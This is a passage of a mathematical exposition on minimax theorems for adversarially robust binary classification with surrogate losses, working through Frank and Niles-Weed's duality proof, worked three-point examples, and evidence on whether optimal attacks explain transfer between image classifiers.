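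The class distributions may be any finite Borel measures on $\mathbb{R}^d$, and any norm may measure the length of a move. The loss must be non-increasing and non-negative, take the lower value at any jump (lower semi-continuity), and tend to zero as the margin grows. The learner may choose any Borel function, including one that takes infinite values.

The theorem does not require the distributions to have densities, so the data can lie on finitely many points, as a training set does, or on a curve in a high-dimensional space. The loss does not need to be convex either, so the theorem covers the $\rho$-margin loss and the sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{\alpha})$, which level off for badly misclassified inputs.

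### Why a standard minimax theorem is not enough

Von Neumann's theorem covers games with finitely many options, but here both players have infinitely many. Maurice Sion's 1958 theorem is the usual tool for infinite games. It requires each player's choices to form a convex set, and at least one of the two sets to be compact. The payoff must be quasi-concave and upper semi-continuous in the maximiser's choice, and quasi-convex and lower semi-continuous in the minimiser's. Quasi-convexity means that a blend of two choices never has a larger loss than the worse of the two.

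The adversary chooses distributions from $W_\infty$ balls, which are convex and are compact in the weak topology, where distributions converge if the average of every bounded continuous function does. The payoff is linear in $\mathbb{P}_0'$ and $\mathbb{P}_1'$, but it depends on the learner's $f$ through $\phi$ and is not quasi-convex in $f$, so Sion's theorem does not apply. For example, take the $\rho$-margin loss with $\rho=1$ at a point where $\eta=\tfrac12$. Scores of $1$ and $-1$ each have an expected loss of $\tfrac12$, but their average, $0$, has a loss of $1$ whichever label is right.

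Even with a convex loss, the payoff can fail to be upper semi-continuous in the adversary's attack. Suppose the hinge loss $\phi(f)$ for label $+1$ is 2 at inputs to the right of zero and 0 elsewhere. An adversary that places a unit of mass at $1/n$ gets a payoff of 2 for every $n$, but the limiting attack places the mass at zero and gets 0. Upper semi-continuity would rule out this drop. It would hold if the learner could use only continuous functions, and the proof below imposes this restriction for one step.

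For the zero-one loss, the learner picks the region where it predicts $+1$, and two regions have no average. Pydi and Jog give this as their reason for not using Ky Fan's minimax theorem, which is related to Sion's and which others had applied to randomised classifiers.

### From robust testing to the zero-one loss

Pydi and Jog turned instead to robust statistics. In a hypothesis test, a statistician must decide which of two distributions produced an observation. A robust test replaces each distribution with a set, such as all distributions close to it, and the statistician must decide which set contains the distribution that produced the observation. Peter Huber and Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that certain pairs of sets contain a least favourable pair of distributions. A statistician who uses the best test for this pair does at least as well against any other pair from the two sets.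 The least favourable pair and its best test therefore form a saddle point of the game in which the opponent picks the distributions and the statistician picks the test.

The condition on the sets concerns the upper probability $v(A)$, the largest probability that any distribution in the set gives to a region $A$. Huber and Strassen required $v$ to be a 2-alternating capacity. A capacity, in Gustave Choquet's sense, is a set function that grows with $A$ and satisfies some continuity conditions but need not add up over disjoint regions. It is 2-alternating if

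$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\le v(A)+v(B)$$

for all $A$ and $B$.

In the classification game, Lemma 3 gives $v(A)=\mathbb{P}_1(A^\varepsilon)$, where $A^\varepsilon$ is the set of points within $\varepsilon$ of $A$. A point is within $\varepsilon$ of $A\cup B$ exactly when it is within $\varepsilon$ of $A$ or of $B$, so $(A\cup B)^\varepsilon=A^\varepsilon\cup B^\varepsilon$. A point within $\varepsilon$ of $A\cap B$ is within $\varepsilon$ of both sets, so $(A\cap B)^\varepsilon\subseteq A^\varepsilon\cap B^\varepsilon$. Therefore $v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\le\mathbb{P}_1(A^\varepsilon\cup B^\varepsilon)+\mathbb{P}_1(A^\varepsilon\cap B^\varepsilon)=\mathbb{P}_1(A^\varepsilon)+\mathbb{P}_1(B^\varepsilon)=v(A)+v(B)$.

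Pydi and Jog used this property to prove the minimax theorem for the zero-one loss on $\mathbb{R}^d$, and showed that both players have an optimal choice. Their second proof works in any complete, separable metric space in which every two points have a midpoint. When the two classes are equally common, the adversary can pair inputs labelled $-1$ with inputs labelled $+1$ that are at most $2\varepsilon$ away. If it moves first, it can send both members of each pair to their midpoint. Every classifier is wrong about one of the two, so the adversary guarantees an error of at least $\tfrac12(1-D)$, where $D$ is the smallest fraction of each class that has to stay unpaired. Strassen's theorem about couplings implies that if the learner moves first, it can choose a region that keeps its error arbitrarily close to this value. For classes of unequal size, Pydi and Jog had to extend Strassen's theorem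 to distributions with different total masses. In these more general spaces, they show that the learner can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, but they do not show that an optimal region exists.

Frank and Niles-Weed describe the theorem on $\mathbb{R}^d$ as limited to class distributions with densities. The January 2022 version of Pydi and Jog's paper does not include this condition in the theorem's statement. The condition may be implicit, because the learner can choose any Lebesgue-measurable region. Suppose one class is spread evenly along a line segment in the plane. Every subset of the segment has zero area and so is Lebesgue-measurable in the plane, but some of these subsets have no well-defined length. If the learner chooses one of these subsets, the probability of error is undefined.

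Pydi and Jog wrote that it was unclear whether their equilibrium results extended beyond binary classification with the zero-one loss.

### Letting the learner choose losses instead of scores

For surrogate losses, the obstacle was that the learner's choice enters the payoff through $\phi$. Frank and Niles-Weed remove it by letting the learner choose the losses directly. At each point $\mathbf{x}$, the learner chooses a non-negative loss $h_1(\mathbf{x})$ for inputs labelled $+1$ that end up at $\mathbf{x}$, and a non-negative loss $h_0(\mathbf{x})$ for those labelled $-1$.

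Without some restriction the learner would name zero everywhere. A real score function produces $h_1=\phi(f)$ and $h_0=\phi(-f)$, and the weighted average of these two losses is never below the minimal conditional risk. The relaxed problem keeps only this consequence:

$$\eta\,h_1(\mathbf{x})+(1-\eta)\,h_0(\mathbf{x})\;\ge\;C^*_\phi(\eta)\qquad\text{for every }\eta\in[0,1].$$

As $\eta$ runs from 0 to 1, the left side traces a straight line from height $h_0$ to height $h_1$. The condition is that this line must lie on or above the graph of $C^*_\phi$. (In the paper's formal definition, $h_0$ and $h_1$ have changed places. The swap is harmless because the condition has to hold for every $\eta$ and $C^*_\phi(\eta)=C^*_\phi(1-\eta)$.)

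Write $S_\phi$ for the set of pairs that meet the condition. The learner now minimises

$$\Theta(h_0,h_1)=\int\sup_{\|\mathbf{h}\|\le\varepsilon}h_1(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h})\,d\mathbb{P}_1+\int\sup_{\|\mathbf{h}\|\le\varepsilon}h_0(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h})\,d\mathbb{P}_0$$

over $S_\phi$. This problem is convex whatever $\phi$ is. The conditions on $h_0$ and $h_1$ are linear, and the worst case of a sum is at most the sum of the worst cases, which makes $\Theta$ convex.

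Pydi and Jog's proof depends on the same convexity. Let $h = \mathbf{1}_A + \mathbf{1}_B$, which equals 2 where $A$ and $B$ overlap. The average worst-case value of $h$ under $\mathbb{P}_1$ is $v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)$, while the separate averages for $A$ and $B$ add up to $v(A)+v(B)$. For functions of this form, the inequality between the two sums is $v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B) \le v(A)+v(B)$, which is the 2-alternating property.

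We can interpret the relaxation as letting the learner randomise. If the learner draws its score at each point at random, the adversary faces the expected losses $h_1=\mathbb{E}\,\phi(\text{score})$ and $h_0=\mathbb{E}\,\phi(-\text{score})$, and these satisfy the condition. Conversely, for any pair in $S_\phi$, the learner can obtain losses at least as small by randomising, though possibly only in the limit. We can therefore prove that the relaxation leaves the optimal value unchanged by showing that the learner does not need to randomise.

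With the exponential loss, the condition simplifies to $h_0h_1\ge1$. The score $f=-\ln h_1$ has losses $h_1$ and $1/h_1\le h_0$, so a single score does at least as well as any pair $(h_0,h_1)$ that satisfies the condition. A similar argument works for every convex loss, because replacing a random score by its average never raises either expected loss.

For the $\rho$-margin loss with $\rho=1$, by contrast, the condition simplifies to $h_0+h_1\ge1$. A fair coin toss between the scores $1$ and $-1$ gives the pair $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which no single score can give because every score has a loss of 1 on at least one of the labels. The learner therefore has many more choices in the relaxed game than before, and the rest of the proof is needed to show that they do not lower the value.

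### Duality for bounded data

The tool for the relaxed problem is the Fenchel-Rockafellar theorem. Let $\Theta$ and $\Xi$ be convex functions on a normed space $E$ that are both finite at some point where $\Theta$ is continuous. Then

$$\inf_{z\in E}\big[\Theta(z)+\Xi(z)\big]=\max_{z^*\in E^*}\big[-\Theta^*(z^*)-\Xi^*(-z^*)\big],$$

where $E^*$ contains the continuous linear functions on $E$ and $\Theta^*(z^*)=\sup_z[z^*(z)-\Theta(z)]$. It follows from the definition of $\Theta^*$ and $\Xi^*$ that every $z^*$ on the right gives a lower bound for the left side. The theorem adds that the best of these bounds is exact and that some $z^*$ attains it.

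Suppose for now that all the data lie in a compact (closed and bounded) set $K \subset \mathbb{R}^d$. Frank and Niles-Weed take $E$ to be the pairs of continuous functions $(h_0,h_1)$ on the points within $\varepsilon$ of $K$. They set $\Xi$ to 0 on $S_\phi$ and $+\infty$ elsewhere, so minimising $\Theta+\Xi$ means minimising $\Theta$ over $S_\phi$. The constant pair $h_0=h_1=C^*_\phi(\tfrac12)$ belongs to $S_\phi$ because $C^*_\phi$ is largest at $\tfrac12$, and $\Theta$ is finite and continuous at this pair.

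By the Riesz representation theorem, every continuous linear function on $E$ has the form $\int h_0\,d\mathbb{P}_0'+\int h_1\,d\mathbb{P}_1'$ for some signed measures $\mathbb{P}_0'$ and $\mathbb{P}_1'$. The restriction to measures that are legal attacks comes later, from calculating $\Theta^*$ and $\Xi^*$.

The part of $\Theta^*$ that involves $h_1$ is

$$\sup_{h_1}\Big[\int h_1\,d\mathbb{P}_1'-\int\sup_{\|\mathbf{h}\|\le\varepsilon}h_1(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h})\,d\mathbb{P}_1\Big].$$

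If $\mathbb{P}_1'$ lies in the $W_\infty$ ball, the difference is never positive by Lemma 3, and it is zero for $h_1=0$. If $\mathbb{P}_1'$ is a positive measure outside the ball, some continuous $h_1$ makes the difference positive, and multiplying this $h_1$ by a large constant makes the difference arbitrarily large. So $\Theta^*$ is 0 for attacks within the budget and $+\infty$ for those that exceed it.

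Such an $h_1$ exists, again by Strassen's theorem. If the adversary cannot turn $\mathbb{P}_1$ into a distribution $\mathbb{P}_1'$ of the same mass, then $\mathbb{P}_1'$ has more mass on some closed region $A$ than $\mathbb{P}_1$ has within $\varepsilon$ of $A$. We can then take $h_1$ to be a continuous function that equals 1 on $A$ and falls quickly to 0 outside it.

For $\Xi^*$ we need the smallest value of $\int h_1\,d\mathbb{P}_1'+\int h_0\,d\mathbb{P}_0'$ over continuous pairs in $S_\phi$. This sum equals $\int[\eta'h_1+(1-\eta')h_0]\,d\mathbb{P}'$, which is at least $\int C^*_\phi(\eta')\,d\mathbb{P}'$ by the condition defining $S_\phi$. The learner would reach this bound by playing the best score at each point, but the resulting losses may be discontinuous.

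Frank and Niles-Weed therefore approximate them. They raise $h_1$ to at least a small constant $c>0$, replace it by a nearby Lipschitz function (one whose slope has an upper limit), and choose the smallest $h_0$ that the condition permits,

$$h_0(\mathbf{x})=\sup_{0\le\eta<1}\frac{C^*_\phi(\eta)-\eta\,h_1(\mathbf{x})}{1-\eta}.$$

Since $h_1\ge c$, only values of $\eta$ up to some $k<1$ matter. The denominator is then bounded away from zero, so $h_0$ is Lipschitz too, and the extra loss can be made arbitrarily small. This step uses the assumption that $\phi$ tends to zero, which makes $C^*_\phi(1)=0$.

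The right side of the Fenchel-Rockafellar equation has now become the adversary's problem, the maximum of $\int C^*_\phi(\eta')\,d\mathbb{P}'$ over the two balls. The theorem also supplies an optimal attack. Allowing Borel pairs as well as continuous ones can only lower the minimum of $\Theta$, and weak duality prevents it from falling below the adversary's value. Hence

$$\inf_{(h_0,h_1)\in S_\phi}\Theta(h_0,h_1)\;=\;\max_{\substack{\mathbb{P}_0'\in\mathcal{B}^\infty_\varepsilon(\mathbb{P}_0)\\ \mathbb{P}_1'\in\mathcal{B}^\infty_\varepsilon(\mathbb{P}_1)}}\int C^*_\phi(\eta')\,d\mathbb{P}'.$$

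### Data without bounds

The argument fails for Gaussian distributions because their support is unbounded. On an unbounded space, some continuous linear functions on the bounded continuous functions do not correspond to any measure. Restricting $E$ to functions that vanish at infinity would fix this, but no pair of such functions satisfies the condition, because both losses would fall below $C^*_\phi(\tfrac12)$ far from the origin.

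Frank and Niles-Weed instead cut off the data at distance $n$ from the origin, apply the result for bounded data, and let $n$ grow. For each $n$, the truncated data has an optimal attack. No mass can escape to infinity along this sequence, since little of it starts far out and none moves farther than $\varepsilon$. A subsequence of the attacks therefore converges. The limiting attack stays within the budget, and its payoff is at least the limit of the payoffs along the subsequence.

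For the learner, we take a nearly optimal pair for the truncated data and replace both losses by the constant $C^*_\phi(\tfrac12)$ at points farther than $n-\varepsilon$ from the origin. If mass at most $\delta$ lies farther than $n-2\varepsilon$ from the origin, this change adds at most $\delta\,C^*_\phi(\tfrac12)$ to the loss on the full data. This bound tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the relaxed equation holds for all finite Borel distributions.

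### Solving the exponential loss first

The remaining step is to recover a score function from a pair $(h_0,h_1)$. Frank and Niles-Weed do this first for the exponential loss, where $C^*(\eta)=2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$.

Let $(\mathbb{P}_0^*,\mathbb{P}_1^*)$ be an optimal attack with conditional probability $\eta^*$, and let $(h_0,h_1)$ run through a sequence of pairs whose value of $\Theta$ approaches the minimum. Since the minimum equals the payoff of the attack, the gap at $\eta^*$ between the line from $h_0$ to $h_1$ and the graph of $C^*$ must tend to zero at almost every point where the attack puts mass.

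The graph is smooth, so only one line touches it there without crossing it, namely the tangent. This determines both losses:

$$h_1\to\sqrt{\frac{1-\eta^*}{\eta^*}},\qquad h_0\to\sqrt{\frac{\eta^*}{1-\eta^*}}.$$

The hinge loss would not work as well here because its minimal conditional risk has a corner at $\eta=\tfrac12$. Many lines touch the graph at that point, so the losses could keep changing along the sequence.

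At points where the attack places no mass, the losses need not converge, even for the exponential loss. Frank and Niles-Weed take the lower limit of the $h_1$ and the upper limit of the $h_0$ along a suitable subsequence. These two limits still satisfy the condition as a pair, and the value of $\Theta$ at this pair is no larger than the limit of its values along the subsequence, so the pair is a minimiser.

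They then lower $h_0$ as far as the condition allows, to $1/h_1$. The line now touches the graph at every point $\mathbf{x}$ within reach of the data, and the place where it touches is

$$\hat\eta(\mathbf{x})=\frac{1}{1+h_1(\mathbf{x})^2}.$$

The function $\hat\eta$ agrees with $\eta^*$ almost everywhere that the attack puts mass. The proof needs $\hat\eta$ because $\eta^*$ has no definite value elsewhere, and the worst case over a ball can depend on a single point. In the bell-curve game with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the optimal score $x/2$ gives $h_1=e^{-x/2}$, so $\hat\eta(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$.

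### One attack for every loss

The optimal attack on the exponential loss sends almost every input labelled $+1$ to a point that maximizes $h_1$ within $\varepsilon$. Because $h_1$ strictly decreases as $\hat\eta$ increases, this point also minimizes $\hat\eta$ within $\varepsilon$. Likewise, the attack sends inputs labelled $-1$ to points that maximize $\hat\eta$ within $\varepsilon$. Both conditions can therefore be stated in terms of $\hat\eta$, without referring to the exponential loss.

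Now let $\phi$ be any loss that satisfies the assumptions, convex or not. Let the learner play $f^*(\mathbf{x})=\alpha_\phi(\hat\eta(\mathbf{x}))$, where $\alpha_\phi(\eta)$ is the smallest best score at conditional probability $\eta$. This score never decreases as $\hat\eta$ increases, so the loss $\phi(f^*)$ on inputs labelled $+1$ is largest where $\hat\eta$ is smallest. The attack already sends them there. The mirror-image argument applies to the other class, and therefore

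$$R_\phi^\varepsilon(f^*)\;=\;L(f^*,\mathbb{P}_0^*,\mathbb{P}_1^*)\;=\;\int C^*_\phi(\eta^*)\,d\mathbb{P}^*,$$

where $L$ is the payoff of the game and $\mathbb{P}^*=\mathbb{P}_0^*+\mathbb{P}_1^*$. The second equality holds because $f^*$ is a best score at almost every point where the attacked data lie.

The learner can guarantee a loss no greater than the left side, and the adversary can guarantee a loss no less than the right side. By weak duality, both sides equal the value of the game. The minimum of the relaxed problem lies between them, so it also equals this value, and the learner gains nothing by mixing.

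Frank and Niles-Weed prove the relaxed equation for every loss, but this last argument requires it only for the exponential loss. Because that loss is convex, convex duality gives the attack, and monotonicity shows that the same attack works for the other losses. The argument therefore avoids the non-convexity that prevented the use of Sion's theorem.

For example, on the bell curves with the $\rho$-margin loss and $\rho=1$, $f^*$ is $1$ for $x>0$ and $-\infty$ for $x\le0$. With these scores the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the value is 0.309, the same as for the zero-one loss.

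### The zero-one loss again, and a parallel result

The zero-one loss does not meet the assumptions, because a score of zero counts as $-1$, so the loss for an input labelled $+1$ takes the higher value, 1, at the jump. But the last step of the proof still works if the learner predicts $+1$ exactly where $\hat\eta>\tfrac12$. The attack moves inputs labelled $+1$ to where $\hat\eta\le\tfrac12$ and inputs labelled $-1$ to where $\hat\eta>\tfrac12$ whenever it can, so the error is again the average of $\min(\eta^*,1-\eta^*)$.

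Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, state the zero-one theorem in this generality. They drop the density condition that they attribute to Pydi and Jog, and show that the learner has an optimal classifier that is Borel measurable, not just Lebesgue measurable. They also show that for continuous losses the surrogate theorem still holds when the learner is restricted to finite scores.

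While Frank and Niles-Weed were working on their theorem, Justin Li and Matus Telgarsky independently proved that the adversarial surrogate risk has a minimiser. According to Frank and Niles-Weed, Li and Telgarsky constructed the minimiser from known results about adversarial Bayes classifiers and also described its structure. This construction starts from the zero-one problem and works towards the surrogate, whereas Frank and Niles-Weed start from the exponential loss and obtain both the adversary's optimal distributions and the learner's score.

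## What the optimal classifier and the optimal attack look like

The minimax theorem shows that both orders of play give the same loss, and Frank and Niles-Weed prove in two further theorems that each player has a choice that achieves it. Theorem 8 shows that some pair of perturbed class distributions within the adversary's budget maximizes $\int C^*_\phi(\eta')\,d\mathbb{P}'$. Theorem 9 shows that some Borel score function, chosen by the learner, minimizes $R^\varepsilon_\phi$. The game therefore has a saddle point for every loss and every pair of class distributions that the minimax theorem covers.

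Theorem 9 would be false if scores had to be finite, for the same reason as at a single point with $\eta=1$. Suppose the classes are too far apart for the adversary to move points from both to the same place. A learner with the exponential loss can then assign a score of $n$ wherever the adversary can move one class and $-n$ wherever it can move the other. The resulting loss is $e^{-n}$, which reaches zero only if the scores are infinite.

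### Two conditions for an optimal pair

For any score function $f$ and any attack within the budget,

$$R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)\;\ge\;L(f,\mathbb{P}_0',\mathbb{P}_1')\;\ge\;\int C^*_\phi(\eta')\,d\mathbb{P}'.$$

The left end is the payoff when the adversary responds optimally to $f$, and the right end is the payoff when the learner responds optimally to the attack. By the minimax theorem, $f$ and the attack are both optimal exactly when the two ends are equal, which requires both inequalities to hold with equality. Frank and Niles-Weed call these conditions complementary slackness, a term from linear programming for conditions that link the solutions of a minimisation problem and its dual.

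Equality in the first place means that

$$\int\phi(f^*)\,d\mathbb{P}_1^*=\int\sup_{\|\mathbf{h}\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f^*(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h})\big)\,d\mathbb{P}_1,\qquad \int\phi(-f^*)\,d\mathbb{P}_0^*=\int\sup_{\|\mathbf{h}\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(-f^*(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h})\big)\,d\mathbb{P}_0,$$

so the attack is a worst case for $f^*$ on each class. Equality in the second place means that

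$$\eta^*\phi(f^*)+(1-\eta^*)\phi(-f^*)=C^*_\phi(\eta^*)$$

at almost every point where the attacked data lie. In other words, $f^*$ is what an ordinary learner would choose if the attacked data were clean data and nobody were going to tamper with them again.

The published version of the first condition misprints $\phi(-f^*)$ as $\phi(f^*)$ on the right side of the second equation. Frank gives the correct form. In the bell-curve game with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and the exponential loss, the score $x/2$ and the full shift make both sides of each equation equal to $\tfrac12e^{-1/8}\approx0.441$. With the misprint, the right side of the second equation would be 1.20. The other condition also holds, because the attack gives $\eta^*=1/(1+e^{-x})$, for which the best score is $x/2$.

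If the choices are not optimal, the gaps in the two inequalities show how much each player could still gain. For example, with the score $x/2$ and no attack, the adversary could increase the loss by 0.195 by attacking, and the learner could reduce it by about 0.08 by switching to the score $x$, if the data stayed clean. The sum of the two gaps also limits how far either choice can be from optimal, even if the value of the game is unknown.

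Any optimal score function forms a saddle point with any optimal attack, so the learner doesn't need to guess which optimal attack it will face.

An optimal attack may leave the data unchanged. Frank gives an example in which the inputs are spread evenly over $[-1-\delta,-\delta]$ and $[\delta,1+\delta]$. The label is $+1$ for a quarter of the inputs in the left interval and three quarters of those in the right. If $\varepsilon\le\delta$, the learner can extend the best score for each interval to the middle of the gap, and then practically no permitted move changes an input's score. The game value is therefore the same as without an adversary, 0.866 for the exponential loss. But training without an adversary doesn't constrain the scores inside the gap, so the resulting classifier may be easy to attack there.

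### Three points on a line

In an example constructed for illustration, the input is $-2$, 0 or 2, each with probability $1/3$. The label is $+1$ at 0 and $-1$ at the other two. With $\varepsilon=1$, the attack can move inputs from both classes to the same point only at $-1$ and 1.

Suppose that the adversary moves the inputs labelled $-1$ inwards to those two points. It sends a fraction $t$ of the positive mass to 1 and the rest to $-1$. For the exponential loss, each point contributes twice the square root of the product of the two class masses there, so the learner's best response leaves a loss of

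$$\tfrac23\big(\sqrt t+\sqrt{1-t}\big).$$

This is largest at $t=\tfrac12$, where it equals $2\sqrt2/3\approx0.943$. If the adversary sends all the positive mass one way, it gets only $\tfrac23\approx0.667$.

After the even split, a third of the mass at each point has label $+1$, so the best score there is $\tfrac12\ln\tfrac12\approx-0.347$. If the learner gives this score to every input on the line, its loss is $\sqrt2$ on inputs labelled $+1$ and $1/\sqrt2$ on the others, which averages to 0.943 whatever the adversary does. The even split guarantees the adversary that the learner's average loss is at least this same value, so the even split and the constant score are both optimal.

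The learner has other optimal choices. For example, it can keep the score of $-0.347$ at $-1$ and 1, but assign 3 to the points between them and $-3$ to the points outside. The worst case for every input is still at $-1$ or 1, so the adversarial surrogate risk is still 0.943. But the loss on clean data falls to $e^{-3}\approx0.05$, from 0.943 with the constant score.

A classifier that minimizes the surrogate risk on optimally attacked data may still not be robust, because its scores elsewhere also matter. Suppose the learner keeps the score $-0.347$ at the two meeting points and assigns 3 everywhere else. The classifier is still a best response to the even split, but the adversary can leave the inputs labelled $-1$ at $-2$ and 2, where the loss is $e^3\approx20$, which raises the adversarial surrogate risk to 13.9.

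An attack can likewise be a best response without being optimal. Every attack has a payoff of 0.943 against the constant score, so moving all the positive mass to 1 is a best response. This attack satisfies the first slackness condition but not the second, because it makes the classes equally common at 1, where the best score is then 0. A learner that moved second would use a score of 0 at 1 and $-\infty$ at $-1$, reducing the loss to 0.667.

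The choice of loss affects which attacks are optimal:

| Loss | An optimal constant score | Adversary's guarantee, even split | Adversary's guarantee, all one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $-0.347$ | 0.943 | 0.667 |
| Logistic | $-0.693$ | 0.637 | 0.462 |
| Hinge | $-1$ | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Zero-one | any score of 0 or less | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The even split is optimal for all four losses, but sending the mass one way is optimal only for the hinge and zero-one losses.

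### What all losses have in common

In this example the attacked data determine the conditional probability only at $-1$ and $1$, where it is $\tfrac13$. The function $\hat\eta$ from the proof of the minimax theorem extends it to every point the data can reach. Here we can take $\hat\eta=\tfrac13$ everywhere, so the best score for each loss $\phi$ is $\alpha_\phi(\tfrac13)$. Theorem 9 states that $f^*=\alpha_\phi(\hat\eta)$ is an optimal classifier for every loss and every pair of class distributions.

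As the proof showed, the attack depends only on how $\hat\eta$ ranks the points the adversary can reach, and no loss reverses that ranking. Changing the loss can therefore change how confident the optimal classifier is without changing where the adversary should move the data. Frank and Niles-Weed take this to suggest that the optimal classifier captures something fundamental about the data distribution.

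The exponential loss has a different best score for every value of $\hat\eta$, whereas the hinge loss has a best score of $-1$ for every value strictly between 0 and $\tfrac12$. An attack that is optimal for the exponential loss must follow the ranking exactly, which makes it optimal for every other loss covered by the theorem. Some departures from the ranking do not change the score under the hinge loss, so more attacks are optimal for it.

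Frank proves that every attack that is optimal for a surrogate loss is also optimal for the zero-one loss. The argument is short when the loss $\phi$ strictly decreases around zero. If an input labelled $+1$ can reach a point where $f^*\le0$, its loss there is at least $\phi(0)$. By the first slackness condition, the attack moves the input to a point where the loss is at least that large, so $f^*\le0$ there too. The same reasoning applies to label $-1$, so the attack causes every error that an adversary could cause against $f^*$. By the second condition, $f^*$ predicts the more common label wherever one label is more common in the attacked data, so no classifier makes fewer errors on those data. The learner's guarantee and the adversary's are therefore equal for the zero-one loss as well. The converse is false, since sending all the mass one way in the three-point example is optimal for the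 zero-one loss but not for the exponential loss.

The theorem as stated applies to any continuous, non-increasing loss that tends to zero, but Frank's proof also assumes that the loss is consistent. A loss is consistent if, without an adversary, driving the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the number of errors to its minimum. The result can fail without this assumption. For example, a loss that is zero everywhere meets the stated conditions but makes every attack optimal.

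The proof handles losses that are flat on one side of zero by replacing them with a loss that has the same minimal conditional risk. For the $\rho$-margin loss, this replacement is 1 for negative margins, $\tfrac12$ at zero and 0 for positive margins. The replacement does not take the lower value at the jump, so it violates an assumption of the minimax theorem, contrary to Frank's lemma. The result still holds because the $\rho$-margin loss has the same minimal conditional risk as the zero-one loss.

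In the three-point example, the optimal attack for the exponential loss has to split the mass at 0. Frank and Niles-Weed use a theorem by Heikki Jylhä to show that if the class distributions have densities and the norm is strictly convex, as the Euclidean norm is, each class has an optimal attack that sends every input to a single destination. The function that assigns the destinations is continuous almost everywhere. They leave open whether the same is true for norms such as the maximum norm, which measures the largest change to any coordinate and is often used in experiments on images.

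### Do optimal attacks explain transfer?

An adversarial input made for one neural network often fools another trained for the same task. This is called a transfer attack, and it lets an attacker fool a network without having access to it. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that transfer happens because adversarial inputs are "a property of the data distribution rather than a specific model". By their theorem, an optimal attack is a worst case for every optimal classifier. If a flexible neural network comes close to the minimum adversarial surrogate risk, they expect the same attack to succeed against it.

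Let $V$ be the value of the game. An optimal attack causes a loss of at least $V$ against any classifier, however it was trained, because even the best response to the attack cannot bring the loss below $V$. If a network's adversarial surrogate risk is at most $V+\delta$, no attack on it can cause a loss above $V+\delta$, so the optimal attack is within $\delta$ of the most damaging attack on that network. For a network trained without any defence, $\delta$ may be very large, and the guaranteed loss $V$ may be a small part of what an attacker could cause.

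The guarantee is also weak when $V$ is small. If the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, $V$ is zero and every attack is optimal, including leaving the data unchanged. Image classes may be close to this case, since people still label an image correctly after a change too small to notice, so a classifier with very low adversarial risk seems to exist. Most of the errors that attackers cause would then come from the networks being far from optimal, and the theorem doesn't explain why such errors should transfer.

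Another difficulty is that real transfer attacks start from one particular network. In the three-point example, leaving the data in place is a worst case for the constant score, with a payoff of 0.943, but its payoff is only 0.05 against the optimal score function that uses 3 inside and $-3$ outside. An attack can therefore be a worst case for one optimal classifier and almost harmless to another. The theorem guarantees transfer only for attacks that solve the adversary's problem, and Frank and Niles-Weed describe computing such attacks as an open problem.

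Much of the evidence for transfer comes from networks trained in the ordinary way. Adversarially trained networks test the explanation better, because they are at least trained to minimise the adversarial surrogate risk. Transfer studies often call the network used to make the attack a "surrogate", but "source" avoids confusion with the surrogate loss.

*RobustBlack* (2024) compared ordinary and robust source networks. Against robust targets, attacks made on robust sources had a success rate 6.42 percentage points higher than attacks made on ordinary ones, averaged over attacks and targets. One attack on a highly robust Swin-L network succeeded 8.16% of the time with a robust source and 0.53% with an ordinary one. Against an ordinary ResNet50, attacks made on ordinary sources succeeded more often, by an average of 35.19 percentage points.

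*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested four ordinary classifiers and four robust ones on 500 images that all of them classified correctly before the attack. Attacks transferred more strongly among the robust classifiers than between them and the ordinary ones. This is roughly what we would expect if adversarial training pushed different networks towards the same optimum.

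*Defense That Attacks* (2025) used 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attacker had full access to the source model but could not query the target. Attacks made on adversarially trained sources transferred better than those made on ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with the ResNet50 result in *RobustBlack*, and the difference may come from the choice of targets or from how strongly the sources were trained.

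*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trained an auxiliary network to generate perturbations against one source model, which misclassified 2,336 of the perturbed examples. It then tested the same examples on eight other models, four of them vision transformers. Some of the errors transferred, but transfer was weaker when the architecture differed. If adversarial inputs depended only on the data distribution, changing the architecture should have made little difference.

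These results support the explanation only modestly. Stronger transfer between robust networks fits the theorem, but it could also occur because similar training methods leave similar weaknesses. The success rate of 8.16% on Swin-L is hard to interpret without knowing how often an attacker with full access to that network would succeed. If the source network, the target network and the transferred attack were all close to optimal, full access should help very little. The experiments also mostly use image classifiers with many classes, whereas the theorem covers only two. A more direct test would use a two-class task, compare transferred attacks with full-access attacks on the same targets, and vary the training method while keeping the data fixed.

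## When choosing first does cost a player

The minimax theorem assumes that the learner can choose any Borel score function. In practice, the learner chooses from a smaller set, such as linear functions or neural networks of a fixed size. With this restriction, it can incur a higher loss by choosing first than by choosing after it sees the attack.

### Two classifiers and three points

Meunier and colleagues give a small example of this. The data are from the earlier game where the adversary could not split the mass at a point. Half the inputs are at $0$ with label $-1$, a quarter are at $-1$ with label $+1$, and a quarter are at $1$ with label $+1$. But the budget is now $\varepsilon=1$, and the learner may use only two classifiers. The left classifier has score $-x-\tfrac12$, so it predicts $+1$ to the left of $-\tfrac12$. The right classifier has score $x-\tfrac12$, so it predicts $+1$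 to the right of $\tfrac12$.

On clean data, each classifier is wrong only about the $+1$ inputs on the far side, which are a quarter of the total. The adversary can do much more damage. It can move all the inputs labelled $+1$ to 0, where both classifiers predict $-1$. It can also move the inputs labelled $-1$ from 0 to $-1$, which fools the left classifier, or to $1$, which fools the right one. No single destination fools both. The error is therefore:

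| Learner's classifier | Inputs at 0 move to $-1$ | Inputs at 0 move to $1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1/2 |
| Right | 1/2 | 1 |

This is matching pennies with losses of $\tfrac12$ and 1 instead of 0 and 1. If the learner commits to one classifier first, its error is 1. If the adversary first commits to sending all the inputs at 0 to one side, the learner picks the classifier that is correct on that side, and its error is $\tfrac12$.

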